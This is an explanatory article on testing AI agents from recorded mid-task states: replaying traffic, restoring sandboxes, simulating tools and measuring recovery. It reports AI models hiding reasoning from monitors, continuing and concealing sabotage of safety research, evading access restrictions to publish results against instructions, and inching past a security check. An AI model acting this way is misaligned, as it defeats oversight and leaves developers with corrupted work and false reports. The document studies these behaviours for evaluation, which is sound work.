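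To identify misaligned behaviour, the graders also need the model to reveal its intentions in its private reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and this may be getting less reliable. According to the Astra card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, so some of the drop from 73 serious cases to 34 could come from graders having less to see. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Tomek Korbak, a main contributor to the deployment simulation paper, told readers that he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", according to the AI news outlet Transformer.

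The hardest behaviour to predict is behaviour that old conversations don't prompt, such as mistakes with a tool that OpenAI has only just added. Old conversations also miss the new requests users make as they learn what a new model is good at. The test on calculator hacking shows that old prefixes can reveal a new way of using an existing tool, but not that they can reveal how a model will use a new one. The four models in the study were also successive versions of one product, so the method may face harder tests later even if the tools stay the same.

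### Can outsiders check a developer's forecasts?

OpenAI built the models in this study, owns the conversations, chose the graders and reported the results. It made the results more credible by registering its forecasts in advance and publishing corrections that made its own method look worse. But because the conversations are private, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with real use.

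Outsiders can run replays on public conversations instead. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

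Estimates from WildChat replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means an estimate of about 4 or 24, which is rough but can separate a common problem from a rare one. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Predictions of which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

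*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Most WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use. So even conversations from two years before the model existed could reveal a problem specific to it.

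Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll graded misaligned behaviour again without it. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to check whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that generates its own scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically.

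It's unclear what this agreement means, because WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests, while Petri is supposed to test for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. A second grader gave nearly the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, which could share the bias. OpenAI could check the WildChat rates only against its own traffic, so the study doesn't show how accurate they are for other companies' models.

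WildChat worked worst for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results or claiming to work in the background. By one measure, errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Few put a model in the middle of a task, with files already changed and tools still to call.

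## How can a tool-using agent be restarted in the middle of its work?

A tester can load a saved copy of the agent's environment, repeat its recorded actions, or have a language model make up the results of its tool calls. Saved copies and repeated actions give the agent real programs to work with, but they can't restore anything outside the tester's control, such as a bank's records. A language model can imitate any service, but its answers may be wrong even when they look real.

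Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix the bug behind the kettle case, where the refund program records a payment before the payment provider has confirmed it. The agent takes these steps:

1. It installs a missing software library.
2. It starts a test server, which keeps running in the background.
3. It edits the refund program.
4. It logs in to the payment provider and sends a one-penny refund as a test.
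5. It receives a timeout error instead of a confirmation.

In the recorded run, the agent sent the penny again, got a confirmation and finished. The tester wants to know what a new model would do after the timeout.

### What the transcript leaves out

The transcript contains every command and reply up to the timeout, but the new model also needs what those commands changed, including the library and the edited program on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving and restoring agents' working environments, points out that such changes persist on disk and that editing the conversation can't undo them.

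The test server is in the computer's memory, which has to match the files on disk. If the tester restores only the files, a program that is still running may have contents in memory that are no longer on disk. A program restored without the files may work on files that have changed since its state was saved.

Some of the agent's permissions, such as its login to the provider, may also have expired by the day of the test. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with controlled permissions, rechecks permissions whenever it makes a second copy of a saved agent, and drops any that are expired, revoked or limited-use. This is sensible for security, but it may leave the copy unable to do something that the original could do at the same point.

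Finally, the timeout doesn't show whether the penny payment went through. That is recorded in the provider's database, which the shop doesn't control.

The tester could avoid this reconstruction by connecting the new model to the real systems, but those systems have changed since the recording, and the model might send a hundred pounds instead of a penny. Williams and colleagues rule out using real systems to test unreleased models because the harms they want to forecast, such as leaking sensitive information, could happen during the test.

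### Loading a saved snapshot

The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations. The manual page *Agent Checkpointing* explains how Inspect saves an agent's progress so that a long evaluation can resume after a crash. By default, it saves about every 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It saves the agent's messages, the files in chosen folders of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works), and the evaluation's own data and event history. To resume, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, runs the set-up script again and copies in the saved files.

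In the refund example, this would bring back the conversation and, if it was in a saved folder, the edited program. It would not bring back the test server, because Inspect doesn't save memory, running programs or open network connections. The library could also be missing, because Inspect saves only the user's home folder unless the tester lists others, and many libraries are installed elsewhere. The new model would then get errors that the old one didn't, so the test might measure how well it repairs the sandbox.

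Inspect has other limits that are easy to overlook. It never saves folders named `.cache`, even inside a folder the tester has listed. It saves only between turns, so a tester can't restart an agent halfway through a ten-minute command. For security, it also won't restore certain special files, so a run can't be resumed if the agent has created one in a saved folder.

Most of this is reasonable for crash recovery, because an agent that finds its server gone can start it again. A mid-task test needs more planning, because Inspect resumes from the latest checkpoint and by default deletes all checkpoints once the evaluation succeeds. The tester has to arrange for a checkpoint at the right step and keep it.

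A snapshot of the whole virtual machine, including its memory, would keep the test server running. Dong and colleagues measured two systems that do this, which took roughly a second to save a snapshot and about half a second to restore it. DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot, took 11 milliseconds to save and 2 milliseconds to restore. But even a complete snapshot of the sandbox would not include the payment provider's records.

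### Repeating the recorded actions

If nobody saved a snapshot during the run, the tester can start from a clean sandbox and run the recorded commands again. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this to measure a coding agent's chance of success from different points in its failed runs. After each command, they compared the new output with the recorded output, and the changed files with a record of the original changes. They ignored recognisable harmless differences, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and discarded the run if anything else differed. Of 94 runs, 70 (74%) passed. The others printed values that change from one execution to the next.

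Repeating actions is slow if the tester does it for every test. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, restoring a state by copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating its actions took 14.2 seconds, half of it spent on the repeated actions. Shen and colleagues ran 15,576 continuations, and restoring each one at that speed would have taken about 60 hours in total. Instead, they saved a snapshot every few steps during the replay and started the continuations from those snapshots.

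*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on a model of that name, describes a replay system that rejects a reconstruction if the environment has drifted or if repeating an action would have a further effect. The refund run would probably fail this kind of check. The replay might install a newer version of the library, and it would send a second real penny to return to the point just after the first was sent. The provider might also answer promptly this time, so the timeout that the tester wanted to study would not occur.

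*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, avoids repeated side effects by feeding back the recorded result of a call instead of making the call again. The method first checks that the request matches the recorded one in position and content. It needs a fixed starting set-up and a record of every outside input that affected the run, but the outside services don't have to behave the same way twice. The tester would get the original timeout without sending any more money, but the provider's side would still be missing, so nothing could answer the new model's next request.

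#### What counts as the same state?

A replay can fail a strict check for trivial reasons, or pass one despite a hidden but important difference. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found both problems in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and music. They replayed 71 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

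Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were in the printed text. In 25 runs, the replay first differed in how it printed the expiry of a login. Liu and Lu let these runs continue with the recorded commands, and 24 ended with the same database changes and test results as the original. They could not determine the outcome of the other run. The text differences still aren't safe to ignore, because a live agent might react to them.

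In four other runs, the printed output and the test results matched but the database did not, so a tester who compared only the transcript and the final score would have accepted them. The differences included the phone app's stored users and text messages.

Even reconstructions with matching databases can behave differently. Liu and Lu had two reconstructions of one run with the same output, database contents and test results. They then ran an extra program in both that logged out and tried to use a login token from earlier in the run. The token still worked in one reconstruction, where the program added a playlist, but the server refused it in the other. The run had logged in 20 times. Where the server refused the token, every login had returned the same one, so logging out cancelled it. The other reconstruction had received a different token at each login, so the earlier one stayed valid.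 The list of cancelled tokens was in memory, so the database comparison didn't cover it.

This case shows that a replay can be good enough for the recorded commands and still give a wrong result for a new one. It is a single case from an old version of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

Discarding failed replays can also change the distribution of starting states. Under the declared settings, none of the 20 AppWorld runs that used several apps replayed exactly, while all 41 runs with at most one login did. A tester who discarded the inexact replays would have kept mostly simple cases.

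#### Missing history and missing files

Replaying an agent's actions can fail to recreate a state that also depends on earlier tasks. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of how phone-operating agents recover from mistakes, needed to recreate 80 error states, and repeating the recorded actions worked for 65. The other 15 failed mainly because the replay lacked state left over from earlier tasks. For example, some phone screens list apps by most recent use, so the same taps can lead somewhere else if the earlier tasks never happened. *AndroidFlux* rebuilt these 15 states by hand, saved them as snapshots, and adjusted a few details in the recorded history to match.

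Traces from real coding work may not include the files the agent started from. *Trace2Eval* (2026) has agents reconstruct them. The system repeats the recorded tool calls, and a model compares each result with the original. Other agents then correct files or install missing software, and the process repeats. A perfect score means the reconstruction gives equivalent results for everything the original agent did. It is little evidence that files the original agent never opened are correct, and a new model may well open them.

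### When the new model does something different

Suppose the tester has rebuilt the sandbox perfectly, including the library, the server and the edited program. At this point, the old agent sent the penny again. The new model instead queries the provider to check whether the first refund went through.

From here on the recorded results are useless, because the recording contains the provider's reply to a second refund but not to a question about the first. A confirmation of the second penny doesn't show what happened to the first. If the provider's answer about the first refund is "completed", sending another penny would pay the customer twice, but if it is "not found", sending another would be correct.

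Something has to supply the answer, and OpenAI uses a language model for this. Williams and colleagues give this tool simulator four aids:

- **The original trace.** An identical tool call can receive the recorded result, and a similar one can receive something close to it. This also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as the timeout.
- **The codebase from the time of the run, in a container.** If a command doesn't need the network or other outside state, the simulator can actually execute it and return the real output.
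- **A database of tool calls and results from other runs.** This shows the simulator what a tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

In the refund example, the simulator can actually run the shop's own tests inside the container. The original trace doesn't help with the provider's answer, and the database of past calls shows only how such an answer might be worded. Read-only access could provide the answer if the provider still has the record, but the provider's records would now include the second penny, which the old agent sent after the point where the new model took over. If the new model sends another refund, the real records won't include it, so the simulator has to keep track of it for the rest of the run.

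### How convincing were OpenAI's simulated tools?

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs. In the simulated runs, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the shared start of each run, then the real and simulated final turns in random order, and had to pick the real one.

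With all four aids, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose it 50% of the time. Every aid the team tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

This is strong evidence that the aids make simulated runs look more real, but the 49.5% result doesn't establish that they are indistinguishable from real runs. The team tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator's instructions to fool the judge more often and the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. This made the judge harder to fool than an untuned one, but the final simulator may exploit weaknesses that a different judge wouldn't have. The judge and the simulator also used the same underlying model, so they may have missed the same errors. An engineer who knew the codebase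 might have noticed errors that GPT-5.4 didn't.

The two versions also had different agents. If the judge found GPT-5.5's way of working more natural than GPT-5.4's, that could have offset flaws in the tool results and kept the average near 50%. The judge could also have found GPT-5.4's more natural, in which case the tool results were even more convincing than the average suggests.

The sample came only from runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which are the runs where the container helps most. The result may not carry over to an agent that mainly works with email, payments or other services that the tester can't copy.

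Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), a team that includes UK AISI and Anthropic staff, report a less favourable result in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They took the opening request from each of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had the testing tool Petri simulate the rest. The model under test then compared each simulated session with the original. They tried to make the simulation more realistic in two ways: revising each simulated action using the tested model's criticism, and running the model inside the real Claude Code software. With either method alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulated session as the more realistic one less than 20% of the time, and the benefits of the two methods were not additive.

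The two experiments are consistent with each other. Petri had to generate a whole session from one message, while OpenAI's simulator continued a real run with access to the real code. Without the aids, OpenAI's 11.6% is in the same range as Ahlqvist and colleagues' results, which suggests that much of the realism came from the reconstructed surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues also caution that nobody has validated their model-based realism judgments, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's judge.

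Williams and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge of realism. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own internal coding runs with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real runs. This comparison is closer to what a tester needs to know than a realism judgment is, although the averages could be similar even if some individual runs had the wrong outcome.

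### Why a believable reply can hide a wrong outcome

A tool call can return a reply and also have an effect, such as issuing a refund. The judge in OpenAI's test sees the replies, but whether a refund was issued twice depends on the effects.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested these two parts separately. They gave seven language models the exact stored data of a simulated service, a tool call and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict both the reply and the changes to the data, and the researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always left the data alone. On the 300 calls that did change something, they often got the reply right and the data wrong:

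| Model | Reply exactly right | Stored data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |

When a call should have made three or more changes, between 50% and 64% of these models' wrong updates came with a perfect reply. An agent that received such a reply would see no sign of the error until a later call depended on the data.

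The figures probably overstate the problem for a good simulator. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the scoring required an exact match, so a wrong timestamp counted as a failure even though a model can't predict the exact time. OpenAI's simulator can also avoid the problem for local commands by running them, but not for calls to a payment provider that it can only imitate.

Some measures of simulation quality reward plausibility. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments, includes a guide for grading a simulated computer terminal against the real output. The guide also requires consistency with earlier operations, but its realism criterion requires only that values such as file sizes be "within reasonable ranges". That may be good enough for a file size, but a refund's status could reasonably be "completed" or "not found", and the right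 next action is different for each.

A more reliable option is to write a program that imitates the service and keeps its own data. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. To check the programs, the researchers rebuilt the state just before each of 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. The programs' replies were far closer to the real ones than those of the baseline simulator, which gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. An agent may use these codes to decide whether to try again.

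For the refund test, the shop could write a small imitation of the provider with its own ledger and run the new model twice, once with the first penny in the ledger and once without it. A timeout could have left the ledger in either state, and the recording can't show which. If the model checks the ledger and pays the customer exactly once in both runs, the result doesn't depend on a simulator predicting the right version.

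## What do language-model agents do when they take over a task already under way?

Language-model agents do noticeably worse when they take over a task partway through than when they begin the same task from its default start. After a wrong step, they seldom return to the state before it unless someone tells them to. When another model had already begun to sabotage the work, most of the models tested so far continued the sabotage in a few percent of cases.

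### Desktops with work already on them

*OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark in which agents operate a real computer, deliberately starts its tasks from intermediate states. Its designers reason that people often want help when a program is already open or after a crash, not only when the computer has just started up. Before each task, the benchmark starts a virtual machine, copies in any files the task needs, and runs commands that open documents or browser tabs. This avoids saving a full snapshot for each task, which would take up gigabytes.

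*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tests agents on desktops, phones and websites, with tasks that can begin with an open document or a mailbox that already contains messages. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeds on 68.5% of attempts, compared with 77.3% for people, so current agents can often work from a prepared state. Results vary a lot by platform. Three leading models beat the human rate on Linux, but the best agent on iPhones is 33.5 percentage points below the human rate.

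Measuring how much the start matters requires a comparison between different starts for the same task, which neither score provides. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *WorldGUI*, starting with 111 tasks in programs such as Excel, Visual Studio Code and the VLC video player. Annotators wrote short scripts that click around in the program before the agent takes over, which produced 500 altered versions with the same goals. They checked by hand that every altered version was still solvable.

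The table pools the results for the different types of software.

| | Default start | Altered start |
|---|---|---|
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% |
| Agent S2 | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Human experts | 91.9% | 83.8% |

Some altered starts are harder for anyone. People lost about 8 percentage points and the strongest agent lost about 27, so the extra difficulty probably explains only part of the agent's drop.

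About half of the altered versions leave the agent somewhere unrelated to the task, so it has to navigate back first. WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 34.1% of these. It succeeded in 43.1% of the versions that make a small change, such as switching to a different tab, and in 52.1% of the rest, where the script has already completed some of the steps.

Only these last versions are half-finished work in the ordinary sense. Their low success rate is surprising because less remains to be done than from the default start, where the same agent succeeded 67.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the groups contain different mixes of tasks. An agent can fail by repeating a step that the script has already carried out. For example, if its plan starts with opening a drop-down menu that is already open, its click closes the menu.

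The test's design may encourage this mistake. The agents receive the subtitles of a tutorial video for each task, and a tutorial normally begins from the program's usual state, so an agent that follows it literally will redo finished steps. This is a fair test of an agent that has to work from a checklist, but an agent with only the user's request might be less inclined to start from the beginning.

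WorldGUI-Agent guards against such errors by checking the screen before each planned step and deciding whether to carry out the step, skip it or rewrite it. In a version based on GPT-4o, removing this check lowered the success rate from altered starts from 22.2% to 17.6%. The rate from default starts fell even more, from 43.2% to 29.7%, so the check helps in general and doesn't specifically fix the problem with altered starts.

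Each model in this comparison has had several successors, so the gap may well be smaller for today's agents. The high scores on *OS-Omni* can't confirm this because there is no default-start comparison for them.

### Leading an agent off its own path

In WorldGUI, the agent inherits an unusual situation, but it hasn't done anything wrong. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, study what agents do just after a wrong step. Their method, called RETRACE, makes the error states out of each agent's own successful runs:

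1. The agent attempts tasks from OSWorld and a similar benchmark for Windows, and the researchers keep the runs that succeed.
2. They repeat the actions of each run three times and discard the run unless the task succeeds every time.
3. They pick a step in the run as the target, repeat the actions up to that point, and then prompt the same model to go off course, usually for one step.
4. From there, the agent under test may take a limited number of steps.
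5. The researchers then carry out the rest of the original actions, starting from wherever the agent ended up.

The filter is strict because of the last step. If the original actions sometimes fail even when nothing has gone wrong, a failure at the end doesn't show that the agent left the computer in a bad state. About 64% of the possible starting points passed. On OSWorld, the share was around 70% for four of the five models, but only 18% for the fifth, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The results therefore describe tasks where the software behaves predictably. Each model also faces a different set of starting points, so small differences between models mean little.

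Each error state comes from the tested model's own actions, which makes it more natural than one a researcher invents. However, the model was told to take the wrong step. A real mistake often comes from a misunderstanding, such as mistaking one button for another, which may persist when the agent looks at the screen again, so a deliberate wrong click could be easier for the agent to spot.

It is also uncertain how many of the states are errors. Bang and colleagues ran the benchmark's success check on each state and kept those that failed, but a task that stops halfway will normally fail whether or not the last step was a mistake. They also removed steps that consisted only of waiting and states that looked almost the same as the target. Something on the screen had therefore probably changed, but the change need not have been harmful.

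### What counts as recovery

To count as recovered, the agent must return the computer to the target state, and the study checks this in two ways. Let $s$ be the state where the agent stops, $s^*$ the target, and $a_k, \dots, a_T$ the actions that followed the target in the original run. Then

$$
\text{recovered}(s) = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the task succeeds after } a_k, \dots, a_T \text{ from } s\big] \times \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the screens of } s \text{ and } s^* \text{ match}\big].
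$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The screens match if their structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are, is at least 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Replaying the original actions can reveal differences that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a change the agent made to a hidden settings file. The screenshot reveals cases where those actions happen to work even though the agent is in a different state. When the two checks disagree, the formula always counts the attempt as a failure, and human judges agreed in 81% of such cases. The rule is therefore somewhat strict, but mostly sensible as a test of whether the agent returned to the same state.

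The table gives the recovery rates on OSWorld when the agents were not told to go back. Each rate is an average over three sets of starts.

| Model | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Oddly, the three strongest recoverers do worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps don't solve the agents' difficulties with recovery, but the scoring could produce the same pattern even if the agents were coping well. Suppose an agent opens the wrong menu, closes it, and then gets on with the task. After its first step, it is back at the target. By its tenth, it may have finished most of the work, so the screen no longer matches the target. The original actions would then repeat steps the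 agent has already done, and they would count this as a failure to recover.

These rates are therefore not comparable with WorldGUI's success rates. They measure how often an agent returns to its state before the mistake, and an agent can finish a task without doing that. The reasons agents give for their actions also suggest that they rarely try to go back, since those reasons seldom resemble an attempt to restore an earlier state. This evidence doesn't show how often agents overcome the error in some other way.

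In many tasks, the agent should correct an error by moving to a new state rather than returning to an old one. If an agent in the kettle case has refunded the customer twice, it can't return to the state before the second payment, so it has to recognise the duplicate and arrange for the money to come back. RETRACE is much better suited to errors like opening the wrong menu or changing a font by mistake.

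### Telling the agent to go back

Agents recover more often when asked to. In another version of the test, the agent received an instruction to return to the target, a screenshot of it and, in some variants, a summary of the steps that had led there. This raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the two benchmarks. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have the ability to recover but don't use it during ordinary work.

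That is a reasonable conclusion, but the agent learns from the instruction that something has gone wrong and sees what the screen looked like before. In ordinary work, noticing the error may be the hardest part. An agent that can restore the earlier screen when instructed might still fail to notice the error on its own.

EvoCUA-32B, which its developers trained specifically to operate computers, gained little from being asked to recover. Even when asked, it recovered from at most 4.4% of the one-step errors on OSWorld across several settings. The study suggests that training only on runs that move towards the goal may weaken a model's ability to go back. This is still a guess, because the study tested only two specialised models, and the other, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, recovered from between 27% and 32% of the errors when instructed to.

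#### Does recovery help to finish the task?

A separate experiment measured how much perfect recovery would help. The researchers took 83 OSWorld runs in which EvoCUA-32B had failed and had a language model identify the step where each run first went wrong. They restored several earlier states from each run, including the one just before the error, and let EvoCUA-32B try again up to five times from each state. With few attempts, it solved more tasks from any of these intermediate states than from the beginning. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose.

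In these cases, the agent could do more of the task than its failed run suggested. A test that starts just before a serious error can show this more directly than another full attempt, which may fail at a different point. Because the experiment includes only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

Real agents have to recover on their own, and the benefits are then much smaller. When an error detector interrupted the agent and sent it back, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Neither change is convincing, because each figure is an average of only two runs and results in some conditions varied by several points between runs. In a fuller comparison over three runs, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% with the best of four versions of the instructions, and the average gain across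 the four was 2.1 points.

Part of the problem is that an agent can act as if recovery had succeeded when it only half worked. After each recovery attempt, the agent received a message that the environment had been restored, even if it hadn't been. In one run, the agent was supposed to change the font of a document, and the target state had the font list open. After the attempt, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the list were there. The afternoon model in the kettle case could make a similar mistake by believing a note about a refund without checking the ledger.

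### Inheriting sabotage

An agent can also inherit work that an earlier agent has damaged on purpose. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, April 2026) reports tests of this on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 Preview and Mythos Preview. In 297 scenarios, a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and carries out safety research on its own, such as adjusting the behaviour of a future model. In some scenarios, the research would threaten the model's own continued operation.

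From a standard start, none of the four models sabotaged the research. Automated graders flagged a few runs, but human reviewers attributed the flags to grading errors. If each scenario ran once and the runs were independent, a model that sabotaged about 1% of such tasks would still have a reasonable chance of showing no sabotage in 297. The two newer models almost never refused the work, while earlier models had refused more often. All four sometimes completed only part of it.

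The continuation evaluation starts the tested model partway through a run. A separate model generates runs in which an agent reasons about undermining the research and begins to do so, and the researchers refine these runs over several rounds to make them realistic. They then cut each run at various points and give the tested model everything before the cut as its own task history to continue from.

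The graders look at whether the model brings the earlier problems into the open and corrects them, or actively continues the sabotage. The published rates are for active continuation:

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | 0% |

Mythos Preview's rate was 7%, but it may not have exposed the sabotage in all of the other 93% of cases. A model could instead finish the assigned work without adding to the damage or mentioning it, which would still leave the company with corrupted research. A difference of one percentage point is weak grounds for ranking Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, especially as several cuts from the same run aren't independent.

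#### When the reasoning and the report disagree

UK AISI also measured how often the model reasons privately about sabotage but presents its work to the user as harmless. In cases where the inherited history already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview showed this mismatch 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This is more worrying than the difference between 7% and 3%, because a supervisor who reads only the reports would miss most of what Mythos Preview did in these cases. If the 65% rate applied to all the histories, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage and hide it in about 4.6% of runs. The same calculation gives at most about 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

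The model may be imitating the history it was given, since models tend to continue a text in the same style and a saboteur's history may already include concealment. But the other two models continued the same kind of history and rarely hid it, so imitation can't fully explain the behavior. UK AISI says it doesn't know the cause. The 65% comes from a small subset of the runs, so the exact figure is uncertain.

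#### What the 7% can't show

Another model wrote these histories for the test, so they are off-policy and do not come from real deployment. None of the four models started any sabotage in the other evaluation, so there is no sign so far that they would reach such a state on their own. The 7%, like the 30% in the refund example, therefore does not predict the rate in real use.

UK AISI says a model could realistically inherit sabotage if a company uses several models in its research and one takes over a run that another has corrupted. It would then be important for the successor to notice and report the problem. The institute also suggests that models which continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but says nobody yet knows whether this is true.

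The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Kirk and colleagues found that all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked. Opus 4.7 Preview was notably more likely than the others to suggest unprompted that it was being tested, so its 0% is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears. The researchers found little sign that the models recognised the history as someone else's work.

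These results are for particular models and may not carry over to later ones. Anthropic has released newer models since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. A newer model can also be worse at resisting a bad history, even if it is better in most respects. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but is slightly more susceptible to "prefills". A prefill is text that a tester writes in the model's name, and a susceptible model follows it into bad behaviour. Prefills are similar to the sabotage histories but simpler, so susceptibility to them gives some indication of how a model might do on the histories.

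### Rebuilding incidents that really happened

A company that monitors its own agents at work can take bad histories from real use instead of inventing them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, then paused access after the model did things that none of OpenAI's existing tests had revealed.

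In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and then published its results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task when they hit the restrictions.

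The older tests missed the problem partly because the harmful behaviour came after a long series of failed attempts. Earlier models seldom got that far because they stopped sooner, and a short test from a clean start would end too early. A tester with a recording can instead start the model just after it first meets the restriction, or after half an hour of trying, and see whether it stops.

In another case, OpenAI found that the model had worked around a security check in steps that each looked acceptable. A grader given only the next action might pass every one of them. To catch such behaviour, a test needs to grade the earlier steps as well as show them to the model.

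OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and used them while it retrained the model. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI reports that improvements on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the most useful kind of evidence for such a test, because it connects the score to later behaviour. But the company gives no figures, and it made several other changes at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

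#### Testing the safeguards on old incidents

Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed a few of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the monitor in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before taking effect.

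A footnote adds that the model doesn't always repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a company has 20 recorded incidents, and the model would misbehave one time in five from each restored state. All 20 original runs contain misbehaviour, because the company selected them for it. If the company replays each incident once without changing anything, it should expect only about four repeats, so it would be wrong to credit a new safeguard with preventing the other 16.

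There are two ways to avoid this error. The tester can replay the same incidents several times with and without the safeguard and compare the results. Or the tester can measure what share of the misaligned actions that occur in the replays the safeguard catches. OpenAI's statement about caught and missed actions is based on the second method, so the lack of repeated replays doesn't undermine it, though it leaves fewer actions to judge by. Because the set of environments is small and OpenAI published no counts, outsiders can't tell how precise the result is.

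Replaying incidents also tests a safeguard only against things the model has already done. If developers tuned the safeguard on those same incidents, it may do less well against new ones. OpenAI says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and it restored access to the model for only a limited group of staff, under continued monitoring.

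## Which moments of a recorded run should be used as starts?

The choice depends on what the tester wants to learn. Moments drawn at random from recent traffic are best for forecasting how often a model will fail, but they seldom include rare failures. A tester who picks troublesome moments will find failures sooner, but the resulting failure rate is harder to interpret.

| Where to start | Main use | Main weakness |
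|---|---|---|
| Random moments in recent traffic | Forecasting failure rates | Misses rare failures |
| Just before a known incident | Checking a repair | Covers only past failures |
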